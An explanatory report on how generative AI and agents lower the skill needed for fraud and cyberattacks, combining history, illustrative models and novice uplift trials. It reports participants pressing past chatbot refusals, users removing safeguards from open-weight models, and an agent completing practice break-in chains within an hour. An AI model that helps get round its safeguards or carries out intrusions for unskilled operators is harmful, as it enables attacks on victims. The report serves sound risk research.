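# How much human skill AI misuse still requires, and how fast that barrier is falling

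## What is the skill barrier to AI misuse?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. Some people use it to commit fraud, spread disinformation or break into computers. Before AI, these took skill and hours of work, and most people who might have been willing to try lacked the skill or the time. The skill barrier is the protection this gave potential victims. Nobody designed it or maintains it, and AI now does a growing share of the work it depended on.

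The security technologist Bruce Schneier described the change in July 2026 as a widening gap between skill and ability. For most of history, he wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the two were the same because people had to learn how to do something before they could do it. Computers separated the two by letting people with the right program do things they don't understand, and AI is quickly adding to what those people can do.

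Schneier's example of skill is the L0pht, a group of seven hackers from Massachusetts who testified before a Senate committee in May 1998 under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The chairman asked whether they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. According to the hearing transcript, Mudge agreed and added that one of them could do it alone. Schneier considers the claim partly real and partly bravado, but the group's members had spent well over a decade studying cryptography, operating systems and telecommunications. People who ran attack programs that others had written, whom hackers scornfully called "script kiddies", had studied none of these subjects. The number of possible attackers still grew once such programs circulated widely.

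The two groups were more alike than the contrast suggests, because the L0pht also wrote tools. One of its programs recovered Windows NT passwords. A member told the U.S. Senate committee that the program did in days or even hours what security experts had said would take thousands of years. Military and corporate security staff used it to test their own passwords. After a few skilled people had worked out how to recover the passwords, anyone with a copy of the program could do it without the same skill.

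### What an operator needs

"Skill" loosely covers four things that the operator, the person who directs an AI tool towards a harmful end, has to supply. Knowledge is what a book or web page could teach. Practised know-how, which researchers call tacit knowledge, comes from doing a thing many times and is hard to pass on in words. Labour is the hours of work, whoever does them. Judgement is the ability to tell whether a result is good enough to use.

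| | Voice fraud | Disinformation | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How a bank checks who is calling | Which quarrels divide a country | How an operating system controls access |
| Practised know-how | Keeping a doubtful victim on the line | Joking and arguing like a local | Finding out why a program fails on a strange machine |
| Labour | Making hundreds of calls | Posting from dozens of accounts every day | Keeping servers running and answering customers |
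| Judgement | Hearing that a cloned voice is slightly off | Noticing a phrase no native speaker would use | Knowing whether code that runs also does its job |

Help with one row may not help with the next. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory trial with 153 beginners, lists manual dexterity and sterile technique among the skills its tasks required. A chatbot can describe these skills but can't supply them. Labour is easy to overlook because it is dull. *Crime is boring*, a study of cybercrime economies, describes how much of the trade depends on tedious, hidden work by people with little skill.

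Judgement is a difficult case because someone who lacks the knowledge to write a program usually also lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe "vibe coding", where the user asks for a program in ordinary language and pays little attention to the resulting code. This gets small programs running fast, but when they break, the user asks for a repair and can lose the time saved to increasingly obscure faults. A review of attacks on critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026), likewise concludes that AI lowers the need for expertise, but that attackers still need access to the target, a way to validate results and operational judgement. Access belongs in none of the four rows, since even a highly skilled operator may lack it.

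Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's performance, compared with the same person or a similar group without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives internet access without AI as a typical comparison. The choice of comparison matters a good deal because a person who succeeds with a chatbot might also have succeeded with a search engine. Hong and colleagues therefore gave one group only the ordinary internet and the other the internet plus the leading AI models of the time.

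A novice is a person with no training or experience in the task, though researchers often have to accept people with very little instead of none. The term does not refer to intelligence or general education. Half of the participants in that trial were students of the biological sciences, but most of them still counted as beginners at laboratory work, since 84% of all participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of experience.

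The skill threshold is the lowest operator skill at which an attempt succeeds at a stated rate. People tend to omit the rate. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the safety report, warns of ready-made AI tools on underground markets that "lower the skill threshold for attacks", but a threshold means little without a success rate. A scammer who can send a hundred thousand messages can accept a success rate that would be far too low for a plan with only one chance.

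Uplift and threshold can also change separately. If AI mostly makes experts faster, the uplift is large but the threshold stays the same. Schneier observes that all the current systems do better in skilled hands, but a security executive interviewed in the Communications of the ACM article *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* thinks novices get the more noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. Both may be true, since a small absolute gain can be enough to bring a beginner up to a threshold that experts had already passed.

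### The barrier before generative AI

Hughes and colleagues recount that computer crime in the 1980s was the work of a small number of fairly skilled people, who met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to get into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. The web brought in more people during the 1990s. Newcomers, called "skids" (short for "script kiddies"), started with other people's programs and gained skill over time. They outnumbered the core of experts.

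The trend was already familiar by 2002, when *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) graphed the rising sophistication of attacks and the falling technical knowledge of the average intruder from 1980 to 2000. Lipson, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which handled internet security incidents from Carnegie Mellon University, explained that experts packed their methods into toolkits that a novice could set off with a mouse click. The graph is a practitioner's sketch, with a vertical axis that runs from "low" to "high" and has no units. The centre's count of incidents rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet also grew enormously in those years, so it is unclear from the count how much of the rise came from toolkits.

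The cycle that Lipson drew for a single software flaw is more useful. An advanced intruder discovers the flaw and breaks into a few systems. Crude tools appear, and novices begin to use them. Then somebody automates the search for vulnerable machines, incidents peak, and warnings and repairs bring the number down again. Unskilled people had to wait for a skilled person to find the flaw and for someone else to package it, and that delay was part of what protected systems.

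Many of the tools on sale were hard to use, according to Hughes and colleagues, so a second market grew up in helping buyers configure and run them. Sellers then found it more profitable to keep the tools and rent out access with support included. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) defines this model, cybercrime-as-a-service, as offenders renting specialised resources instead of developing them. By 2014, the main services on offer included protected hosting for attack tools and stolen data, according to *Crime Areas* by Europol, the European Union's police agency.

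In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined how far online markets let criminals replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". They divided the common criminal business models into stages (developing the tool or website, distributing it, taking over the victim's machine or account, and cashing out) and compared these with about 44,000 listings from eight anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017.

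Most components were on sale somewhere, but many were niche products with modest turnover. The researchers' lower-bound estimate of sales between criminals was a little over $8 million for the whole period. Services for turning stolen funds into usable money brought in the most. Because trade did not grow strongly, the researchers inferred that some important stages remained hard to outsource. Anonymous markets are only part of the business, since sellers who need to trust their customers use smaller, invitation-only venues. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that criminals could ever buy everything a crime required.

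For some crimes, rented tools came close to removing the need for skill. Europol's *Organised crime online* describes LabHost, a service that rented out tools for phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to collect passwords and bank details. Subscribers paid a monthly fee for website kits, hosting, a choice of institutions to imitate, and a control tool that let unskilled criminals follow and steer their attacks in real time. Police found more than 10,000 users and 40,000 fraudulent domains.

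Public descriptions of cybercrime may also lead us to overestimate the skill it required before AI. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, noticed that almost every cybercrime is presented to the public as a "sophisticated attack", including very ordinary ones, and argued that the people who describe these events have incentives to exaggerate. AI cannot remove a skill requirement that never existed, so the fair comparison is with a rented kit that comes with customer support. By that standard, the gain for an unskilled offender may be small, though almost any tool would look revolutionary compared with the L0pht's decade of study.

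That baseline applies to computer crime. A phishing kit could copy a bank's website, but it could not hold a phone conversation or write a thousand posts that each sounded like a different person. People had to spend time on those tasks, and AI may change them more than the work that kits had already automated.

### From chatbots to agents

AI has changed so quickly that a finding about it needs a date. From the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 until about 2024, most people encountered generative AI as a chatbot, which only answered questions. Hughes and colleagues note that programmers used it much as they had used cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, asking for code and then copying, pasting and running it themselves. An operator who did not know where to paste the code, or what to do when it failed, was stuck.

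Reasoning models became prominent in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer. They break hard problems into smaller ones, which used to be the user's job. This approach led to large gains in mathematics, science and programming.

An agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools. Developers train a model to write short commands, such as an instruction to open or change a file, as well as ordinary text. Software around the model finds these commands, executes them and feeds the results back to the model, which continues until the task is done. This software is called an agentic framework, and it lets a model plan and run many steps with little human direction. Agents were already on the market in 2025, and the safety report cites an estimate that the complexity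 of the software tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. They stand out in 2026 because of what they can now do alone. In July, Schneier wrote that most current AI systems, not only the best ones, could carry out cyberattacks automatically, increasingly "with only minimal prompting".

Companies that offer such models try to limit harmful use with safeguards. The model refuses some requests, filters catch others, and staff monitor accounts and ban some of them. This approach works only while the company runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Schneier expects open-weight models to pass from person to person as the script kiddies' tools once did.

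A commenter on that essay objected that a defence that keeps out one script kiddie keeps out all of them, however many there are. This is a good argument when the attackers all use copies of a single tool, and it helps to explain why packaged attacks did not overwhelm everyone. It is weaker against agents, which can try something else when the first attempt fails. Adapting to a particular target in this way used to require a skilled attacker.

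It is disputed whether unskilled people are getting further with AI. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) reports that accessible AI tools let criminals lower the barrier to entry and be less directly involved in their own crimes. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* reports that Europol expects fraudsters to hand entire workflows to AI agents. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), people who work to keep abuse off online platforms said much the same about scams: "you don't need that much skill". Yet Hughes and colleagues searched underground forums for signs of the change and found no significant fall in the barrier. These accounts need not contradict each other, because they concern different crimes, different offenders and, in part, different generations of AI. They don't establish how much of the barrier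 remains, or for which harms.

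## If AI does most of the steps, how much skill does the whole crime need?

A crime usually takes several steps, and AI helps with some of them far more than with others. The residual skill, meaning what the operator must still know or do, depends on which steps AI leaves to the operator, so counting the steps it has taken over can be badly misleading. Three small models of the chance of success, the hours of work and the number of people able to act help explain why. Their numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real crime.

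### The weakest step

A fraud might have five steps: finding a target, making contact, winning the target's trust, obtaining a payment and turning it into money the fraudster can spend. Suppose an unskilled operator's chances of success at these steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. If every step must work, and success at one step doesn't change the chances at the next, the chance that the whole fraud succeeds is the product of the five.

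| What AI changes | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Finding targets becomes certain | 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Winning trust rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 16.2% |
| Everything except winning trust becomes certain | 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 | 20.0% |

Good AI help with winning the target's trust makes the crime 4.5 times as likely to succeed here, whereas even perfect help with finding targets barely raises the chance of success. If the operator has to win that trust unaided, the overall chance of success can't exceed 20%, even if AI does the other four steps flawlessly.

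Once AI has fixed that step, the last two become the bottleneck. Raising the success rate of one of them from 0.5 to 0.9 now adds 13 percentage points to the chance that the whole crime succeeds, compared with fewer than three before. Economists know this pattern from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's account of it: one failed step ruins the whole product, so making any step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. Kremer was writing about legitimate production, but the same arithmetic applies to fraud.

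Progress in AI may therefore do little for an unskilled offender for years and then suddenly do a lot. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar result for ordinary work: even when machines improve smoothly, employers adopt them in jumps and may have to automate several tasks at once to gain anything. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the location of the bottlenecks matters, not the average share of tasks that AI could do.

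*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the product rule to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the steps' chances of success. The steps don't need to be independent, because the paper estimates each one's chance given that the previous step worked. However, it treats every step as a plain success or failure, and it leaves out methods that would help an attacker but aren't strictly necessary.

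### Retries, purchases and long chains

Simply multiplying the steps' success rates understates the chances of an operator who can try again. Five independent attempts at winning trust raise the chance of at least one success from 20% to 67%, and the chance of completing the fraud to about 12%.

But repeated failures often share a cause. If one target in five trusts everybody and the other four trust nobody, calling each of them five times achieves no more than calling once. AI agents behave a little like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs from METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do. When the same agent attempted the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running an agent again therefore helps less than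 the formula implies. Switching to another target or method may help more, but switching methods requires an operator who knows another one. Some steps, such as a payment to an account that the bank has just frozen, allow no second attempt.

Operators can also buy a step on markets like those that van Wegberg and colleagues studied. In the model, the seller's chance of success at that step then replaces the operator's own. Murray and colleagues distinguish steps where an attacker can try every available method from steps that allow only one. Suppose AI has a 0.2 chance of winning trust and a hired specialist has a 0.5 chance. If the operator can try both and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.6. An operator who can try only one has a 0.5 chance by choosing the specialist but averages 0.35 by choosing at random, so some judgement is still useful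 even when AI or a specialist does all the work.

Long crimes are harder for AI to complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related work. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the results fairly well. Under that rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. For a 99% chance of success, the task can be only about a seventieth as long as one the agent finishes half the time, which matters for a crime that offers only one chance. Ord took the fit as a hint that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from their own mistakes. If so, the operator would have to notice and fix those mistakes.

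Later evidence suggests that the product rule can err in either direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes 23,392 runs by ten models and highlights one, Qwen3 30B, that completed 22.2% of long tasks when the rule predicted 33.0%. But that model wasn't typical. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks, from which the rule would predict roughly 34% on long ones, and they completed 50.5%. This second comparison is rough because it applies the rule to an average.

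Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that METR's curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce the same curve. In four experiments, Zhao asked two open models for either a shorter or a longer series of steps and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The models did worse on those steps in the longer version, largely, it seems, because it came with more material to read. A model's score on a short, isolated test may therefore overstate how well it would do the same step in the middle of a long crime.

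### The hours that remain

The arithmetic is different for labour. If a fraud takes 100 hours and AI takes over 90 of them, the operator still has to work the other 10, so one person can run at most ten frauds in the time that one used to take. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum tenfold, as much as going from 0% to 90% did.

Supervision reduces the gain. If the operator spends one hour checking for every ten hours of AI work, the total is 19 hours instead of 10, and output rises by a factor of 5.3. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, argues that the order of the steps matters too, because the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. An agent that carries out five consecutive steps may need only one check at the end, but if a person has to do every second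 step, the work keeps changing hands. The gain comes once the AI is good enough to make the longer chains worthwhile.

People can spend the time AI saves them on the remaining steps. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which then limit total output. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, an individual worker does the same. A fraudster who no longer writes messages might run ten frauds, or run one and spend far longer on the phone with each doubtful victim. Spending longer on the phone could raise the chance of success at the weakest step of the five-step fraud, even without AI help at that step.

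How much skill the remaining 10 hours take depends on which steps AI does. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that removing the inexpert parts of a job raises the average expertise of what is left, and removing the expert parts lowers it. If AI sends the routine messages and leaves the suspicious victims to a person, the crime takes far fewer hours of human work but still needs someone good at handling suspicious victims. If AI writes the malicious software and leaves the customer complaints to a person, that person may need only patience.

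The tedious work behind much of cybercrime never took much skill. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) describes operators who do such work, administering booter services that knock websites offline for a small fee. Automation could save them most of their hours while hardly changing the skill they need.

### How many people can do it

For the third model, suppose skill at some crime follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an operator must be at least two standard deviations above the mean to succeed often enough. About 2.3% of people meet that standard. If AI lowers the threshold to one standard deviation above the mean, 15.9% do, about seven times as many.

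The effect of lowering the skill threshold depends heavily on where it starts. If skill follows a bell curve, lowering the threshold from three standard deviations above the mean to two multiplies the number of capable people by 17, while lowering it from one to zero only triples the number. Protection that relies on the rarest skills can therefore shrink fastest in proportion. That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the curve's far end, and skill at fraud or malware may not follow a bell curve.

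Most people capable of the crime would never commit it. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is willing, whatever their skill. In a population of 100 million, the fall in the threshold then raises the number who are both willing and able from 23 to 159. If people who become able only because of AI are ten times as likely to be willing as those who were already able, the number rises to almost 1,400 instead. If they are a tenth as likely, it rises to only 36. The fall in the threshold is the same in all three cases, so forecasters need some idea of how willingness varies with skill.

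People who are good at one step may also be good at others. Suppose half of all operators have a 0.9 chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance. Then 41% of attempts will succeed at both steps, because the same people tend to succeed twice. Multiplying the average success rate of 0.5 at each step would give only 25%, so this method can miss a capable minority.

The model also assumes that people act alone, but members of a group can each supply a different skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained scientists. For a group like that, the average member's skill matters much less than whether the group can find one suitable person.

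### Does training filter out malice?

Schneier thinks that skill and intent are linked, and that AI dangerously breaks the link. He argues that any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows how to destroy a bridge, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training for these professions also teaches a moral code. People who get the ability without the training are often outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms. If he is right, the case where newcomers are more willing than existing experts is more realistic than the case where everyone is equally willing.

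His evidence is that such crimes are rare, but that could have other causes. Several commenters on Schneier on Security suggested some. One thought the professions mostly attract people who want to make something useful, while people who want to do harm look for quick means and won't study for years. In that case, the crimes would be rare because few malicious people get the training, not because training makes people good.

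Another commenter emphasised how long training takes, at least five years to become an established engineer and over ten to become a doctor. Throughout, dangerous students have to hide that they are dangerous from teachers who can fail them, which people with poor impulse control seldom manage. The commenter's example was a Rotterdam medical student whose teachers, by this account, delayed his diploma because they considered him unfit to be a doctor. He then killed neighbours and a professor. His teachers kept him out of medicine, but he didn't need a medical degree to kill. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, completed his training and kept his licence while murdering patients over many years.

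Whether training makes people more ethical or just screens out the wrong ones matters little for a short-term forecast, because AI gives the same ability to people who have been neither taught nor screened. It matters more for prevention, since teaching ethics to AI users could help only if the teaching, rather than the screening, prevented misuse before.

A reader also raised a more basic objection, that anyone determined to kill can already find a way, and that we are safe because most people do better by treating each other well. This is persuasive where a simple substitute exists, such as a knife for someone without poison, but less so for crimes that have no crude version. Someone who can't write software or deceive strangers has no obvious way to rob ten thousand people.

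The comparison with doctors also does not fit computer crime well. Hughes and colleagues describe early hackers as a subculture that prized technical mastery and held anti-authoritarian values. They find that newcomers still value the friendships and the identity as much as the knowledge. These hackers' years of learning may have given them a motive and accomplices as well as skill. Someone who learns alone from a chatbot gets neither the ethical training of a medical school nor the encouragement of a hacking forum. None of these arguments is backed by a measurement of how willingness varies with skill, so all three cases in the population model remain possible.

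### From entry to harm

Even if many more people become willing and able, total harm need not rise in proportion. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. Hughes and colleagues set out the resulting framework in six stages:

1. Preconditions make a new crime possible.
2. Would-be offenders have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or resources.
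3. Those who get in compete to find a way to scale up.
4. Bottlenecks slow their growth.
5. The crime spreads further if defenders are absent or ineffective.
6. Saturation, including competition for the same resources, sets a final limit.

The skill barrier is in the second stage. Lowering it lets more people start, but the later stages still limit how much they can steal. Suppose seven times as many fraudsters start work, but the people who turn stolen payments into usable money were already handling their maximum of 100 payments a week. The fraudsters will send far more messages but still cash out only 100 payments a week.

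Saturation limits damage by making victims warier. Murray and colleagues calculate risk from the number of offenders, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. If seven times as many offenders approach the same people, and those people become so wary that each attempt is a seventh as likely to succeed, total damage stays the same. The newcomers may also be worse at the crime than existing offenders, because many of them have only just passed the threshold.

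AI can also increase harm without bringing in new offenders, by easing a bottleneck for existing ones. Hughes and colleagues identify the tedious work of administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to scale for many criminal businesses. Money is another constraint. In a summary of the framework on Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a malware gang can't raise venture capital and has to pay for new products out of its profits, and they compare its finances to those of an ice-cream stall. Software that replaces paid staff would ease that constraint for established gangs at least as much as for beginners.

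These limits are strongest for crimes committed for money. Someone who wants to destroy a hospital's records doesn't need to cash out or compete for victims. For that kind of harm, the number of people willing and able to do it matters much more directly, and even a few more would be worrying.

### Novices and experts

AI can help novices succeed, or it can help experts do more. Combining the success and labour models lets us compare these effects. Suppose an expert has a 0.95 chance of success at each of the five steps, and so completes 77% of frauds. AI can't raise that rate by much, but if it does 90 of every 100 hours of work, the expert's expected successes per 100 hours of their own work rise from 0.77 to 7.7. If the novice from the first model uses the same AI, and it also raises their chance of winning trust to 0.9, their expected successes rise from 0.036 to 1.62.

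The novice's output has grown 45-fold and the expert's only tenfold, but the expert adds about seven frauds and the novice fewer than two. About five such novices would match one expert. Since novices are far more numerous, they could still do most of the additional damage if enough of them are willing and the later stages don't stop them.

Experts may well benefit from AI earlier than beginners, because they know what to ask for and can spot a wrong answer. A model that is right only half the time can save an expert work but mislead a beginner. A trial that recruits only beginners, as Hong and colleagues' did, can't detect this benefit to experts.

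Nor does a gain for novices from one generation of AI guarantee the same pattern from the next. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model jobs with two tasks, where workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they can. In one version, output is the square root of the two skill levels multiplied together. Give an expert a skill of 9 at both coding and persuasion and a novice a skill of 4 at both, so that their outputs are 9 and 4. These numbers are again only an illustration:

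| AI's coding skill | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

An AI that codes as well as the expert helps only the novice, which narrows the gap between them. Once the AI codes better than either, both use it, and the expert's advantage at persuasion matters more. In a later version of the paper, Benzell and Myers (2026) report that the gap narrows and then widens in many of the cases they study.

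The result depends on people who are good at one task also being good at the other. If people who are good at one tend to be bad at the other, the order in which they gain from AI can change. A persuasive fraudster who can't code might gain from a coding AI before a competent programmer who can't talk to strangers, even if the fraudster was already the more successful criminal. Benzell and Myers list ten experiments on generative AI in legitimate jobs, from legal work to taxi driving. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them and widened it in three.

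Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern for cyberattacks either. They modeled nine attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. Most of their estimates came from language models simulating security experts. Human experts assessed one of the nine attacks and estimated a much larger increase in risk than the language models did.

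## What happens when novices get AI in controlled trials?

Researchers can run a randomised controlled trial to test how much AI helps unskilled people. They randomly choose which participants get AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Talented people should end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI.

Luck can produce a difference too, especially when few people take part. Researchers call a result statistically significant if luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A small trial can miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that AI had no effect.

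Researchers can't ask volunteers to steal from people or make a dangerous virus, so the trials rely on substitute tasks. Trials of computer attacks usually use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice machine with deliberate weaknesses and look for a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In biology trials, participants answer questions on a computer or do laboratory work with harmless materials.

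### Breaking into computers with a chatbot's help

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had a technical background. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a break-in from start to finish.

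Completion rates on the easiest chain were higher with AI than without, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain can still be inconclusive. Suppose 40 novices had AI, another 40 didn't, and about half of them finished. (RAND's actual numbers may differ.) Chance alone could then easily produce a gap of up to about 22 points in either direction. Whether novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain, because both gains are uncertain. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly call the evidence that they did "limited".

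The harder attack chains are better evidence about the skill threshold than about uplift. Even people with a technical background couldn't complete a difficult attack in a working day with chatbot access.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every step. Help with the first steps changes the outcome only for people who can manage the rest, but it could matter more over several months if people who would have given up on the first evening keep learning. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

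Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. These figures could understate AI's benefit, because any slow participants who finished only because they had AI would lower the AI group's average speed.

The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of chatbots and their safeguards, and someone using a model without safeguards might have done somewhat better.

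When most people fail a task, completion rates hide how far they got. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted individual steps and found clearer signs of progress. It used eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try, and experts checked the steps. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts. Those with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

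That result depends somewhat on the method. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each task and then combined the eight estimates, they found a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI would do better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if AI had no effect.

Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who worked both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided scores, some of this improvement may not have come from the AI code, because people who do badly once have often been unlucky and tend to do better the next time even without help.

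*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues) compared 24 novices with 24 experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. Each participant analysed two programs, one with AI features in the analysis tool and one without, and explained in writing how to reach the flag. The researchers marked each explanation out of 8 and divided the mark by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

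With AI models from the GPT-4o generation, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts gained almost nothing. Benzell and Myers' model predicts this pattern for an AI that is better than the novices and about as good as the experts.

The 98% figure needs some caution, however. Basque and colleagues give the novices' unaided rate as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another, and their rate with AI as 0.07. On the higher baseline, the gain would be only about a sixth. These novices also averaged two years' experience in reverse engineering, so they were much more experienced than complete beginners.

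AI helped most with familiar material. It correctly named 85% of the functions that implemented well-known, publicly documented algorithms, compared with 66% for humans. One novice was "kinda mind blown" by how quickly it recognised them. On the other functions, AI scored 57% and humans 65%, which was not a significant difference. AI also added many extra labels and comments to the programs, but these had no measurable link to better understanding. Some experts lost time on vulnerabilities that AI reported but that didn't exist.

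These studies suggest that chatbots helped novices get modestly further through the steps of an attack in 2025. The novices still had to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when it was wrong.

### The same attacks with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retried the RAND trial's challenges with an agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had finished in eight hours. The fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

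The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no meaningful knowledge of security, and otherwise stepped in only when a process froze. A user in this test therefore only needed to install the program, describe the goal in ordinary language and notice when the program had stopped working. Some people would find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help with it.

RAND published the original trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June. The retest describes AI as of April, so by the time the trial was published, agents could already do everything its participants had failed to do. A reader who relied on the May report alone would have badly underestimated what an unskilled person could do with the tools then on sale.

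In the retest, the models were newer and could use tools, and a person no longer had to relay each instruction from the chat window to the machine. Because these changes happened together, the retest can't show how much each one contributed.

Computing power may also matter. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps against a company network and one of 7 steps against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power an agent could use brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of the gains levelling off. An operator can therefore buy some of the progress that used to require skill, at least on targets like these.

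Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves in the retest and recruited no new participants. They contributed so little that novices would plausibly do equally well, but the retest did not test this. Experienced people may use judgement without noticing it, for example by waiting when a beginner would interrupt, or by seeing at once that a process has frozen.

There is little direct evidence about how beginners perform with AI agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) examined novice entry into capture-the-flag challenges with an agentic framework called Cybersecurity AI. The framework made starting easier by providing an overview, structure and guidance, much like the onboarding effect in the RAND trial, but it also created new problems of trust and dependency. This was a small case study of learning, so it doesn't show how often an unskilled attacker would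 succeed.

Some of the retest's speed may also come from earlier work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. The researchers treat this mainly as a warning that attackers could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. But at least one run therefore had a head start, although that would hardly explain the whole difference between an hour and a failed eight-hour attempt.

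The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. Nobody was watching the practice machines, whereas a company's security staff might notice strange activity, cut off the intruder and repair the flaw. Participants in a capture-the-flag challenge also know that a way in exists and that the prize is worth finding, while real attackers have to choose a target without knowing either. Tests of attackers alone leave out any help AI may give defenders.

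Sperisen and colleagues conclude that many systems whose owners haven't patched known flaws may be open to unskilled novices "very soon, if not now". The evidence supports this fairly well, because the test resembled an attack on an unwatched machine with a known flaw. The retest gives little idea of how a novice with an agent would do against a company with an alert security team and up-to-date software.

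### Biology on a screen

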